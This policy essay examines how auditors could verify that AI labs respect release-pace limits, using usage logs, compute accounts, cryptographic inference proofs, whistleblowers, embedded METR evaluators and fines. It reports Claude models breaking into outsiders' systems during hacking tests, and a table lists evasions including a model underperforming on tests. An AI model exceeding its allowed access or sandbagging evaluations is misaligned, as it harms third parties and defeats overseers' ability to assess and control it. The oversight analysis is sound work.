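Usage logs record what people asked a model to do and what it did. They are probably the best evidence of when staff began using it and for what, but they can be incomplete even when a lab tries to be thorough. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of models breaking into outsiders' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set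 of transcripts that staff noticed only in August, while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years to finish. Auditors will therefore have to use AI for most of the reading, preferably a model other than the one they are auditing. A bigger problem is that the archive may be incomplete. If a lab can overlook a set of logs by accident, a lab that wants to hide a model can leave that model's logs out.

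Compute accounts could expose the missing logs. An auditor would estimate how many chips the logged work needed and compare that with the number running. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and its logs account for 92,000. The other 8,000 might be idle, broken or running an undeclared model. They could supply the hypothetical testing cap of a million chip-hours in just over five days. The accounts would therefore have to be accurate to within a few per cent, and they would still miss chips rented in another company's name.

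Customers can't check a model's fingerprint because they never see its weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method in which a company commits to a model and then proves that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. However, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts their overhead at 70 to 95 times.

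An auditor could save compute by checking proofs for only a random sample of answers. If a lab secretly used a weaker model for 1% of its answers, checking 300 would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Even if each proof took as much compute as 95 ordinary answers, the whole check would take as much as 28,500 answers, which is very little for a service with millions of users. This method would work well for detecting a weakened public model, but it can't reveal an internal model that the lab never declared.

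Whistleblowers can expose a hidden model, because somebody has to build and use it. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties are harsh, interviewing employees and protecting those who speak up may be enough to check how a lab uses its computing power. Kwon and Casper note that California's law protects certain employees who report problems, while New York's does not.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the model. If each of them independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 100 people but only 18% with ten. Whistleblowing is therefore least reliable when only a handful of executives know, and they are the main concern of the insider-advantage argument.

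The next table matches the main evasions with the evidence most likely to expose them.

| Evasion | Evidence most likely to expose it | What could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a model unfinished | Access records and chip-hours | A few executives who count as testers |
| Replacing models before the deadline | Archived fingerprints of every model staff have used | A model missing from the archive |
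| Releasing a weaker version | Cryptographic proofs and tests from customer accounts | Better tools or speed for staff |
| Underperforming on tests | Further training by auditors, and results from real work | Abilities that nobody thinks to test |
| Use by an affiliate or contractor | Contracts and compute accounts for the whole group | Chips rented in another company's name |
| Exaggerating danger | The same tests on public models | A new danger with no public comparison |
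| Storing training data | Records of what went into each training run | Data rewritten to disguise its source |

### Evaluators inside the lab

Evaluators embedded in a lab could use all of this evidence together. Anthropic has gone furthest in accepting them. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

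Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The six METR team members have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can make them redact some sensitive findings.

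The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but is less demanding. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the Accord, each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all three. It is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

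Under the Accord, the external auditor assesses whether the safety controls work. A company could probably meet that requirement with an occasional visit, and the auditor could make the assessment without recording when staff first used a model. Neither the Accord nor Anthropic's commitment to evaluators sets a deadline for releasing anything.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would treat such ties as a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few people and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

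The objection about authority is the most serious for a release limit. An evaluator who reported a missed deadline could lose access the next day, whereas a bank can't throw out its government supervisor. A law could fix this by having the regulator appoint the evaluators and charge the labs for them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included embedded evaluators among the five principles he proposed for legislation in November, so he at least accepts that they should have a legal basis. On independence, METR's published work is more critical of Anthropic than Gyges's verdict suggests.

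### What METR could and could not establish

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of 15 July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR reviewed this argument in October, before its team had employee-like access (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

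Even with this limited access, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They could not establish that the models were aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

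METR saw much more for its next assessment, which covered the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February version, METR had concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

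The public and private versions of the August report also expressed different levels of certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it considered passing two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it concealed how close the company thought it was to a factor of two. A lab reporting on a model just below a legal threshold could do the same.

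Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Publishing this evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

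Evaluators could check compliance with a release limit more easily than they can judge whether a model is aligned, because access records show when staff first used the model. Anthropic's risk report covered an internal-only model, slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, and identified it only as "Model 2". An evaluator inside the company could look up when its internal use began. Outsiders can't, nor can they tell from the label whether Anthropic later released the model under another name. The law should therefore require a permanent public identifier for every internal model and bar labs from redacting the date its use began.

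Evaluators would also need to assess labs between product launches. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment than testing a single model at its public release. The case for periodic assessments is even stronger with a release limit, because a lab that breaks the limit hasn't released the model, so a test at release would never happen.

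### Would a fine deter a lab?

Detection deters a lab only if the penalty exceeds the gain from being late. Suppose a large lab spends $10 billion a year on research, including chips, and has a model it doesn't want to sell. If it released the model on time, its own staff could still use it, but so could rivals. If the model made rivals' research 10% faster, they would gain three days on the lab in a 30-day month. To restore its lead, the lab would need three more days of research, which would cost about $82 million ($10 billion × 3 ÷ 365).

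One extra month of exclusive use is therefore worth about $82 million to the lab, while the maximum fine for a first violation under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million. The lab spends $1 million on research every 53 minutes, so the fine would deter it only if the extra month gave it an advantage over its rivals worth less than 53 minutes of research.

The 10% is an invented figure, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. At 1%, the month would still be worth about $8 million. The calculation also assumes that three more days of research cost the average amount, but buying them in a hurry would probably cost more. If a month of sales would bring in more than $82 million in profit, the lab would release the model on time even without the threat of a fine.

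The next table shows how high the lab's chance of having to pay each penalty must be before breaking the limit is no longer worthwhile. The daily fine assumes that the law counts each day as a separate violation, with a fine of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The last row assumes annual revenue of $20 billion and uses the 3% maximum fine from the EU's AI Act.

| Penalty for being 30 days late | Amount | Chance of paying needed to deter the lab |
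|---|---|---|
| One flat fine | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Daily fine | $88 million | 93% |
| 3% of annual revenue | $600 million | 14% |

A daily fine barely works even if the lab is almost certain to pay it, though it gives a lab that is already late a reason to hurry. A fine based on revenue can work even when violations are much less likely to be detected. Both would depend on a regulator more willing to pursue late labs than the FDA was to pursue late clinical trials.
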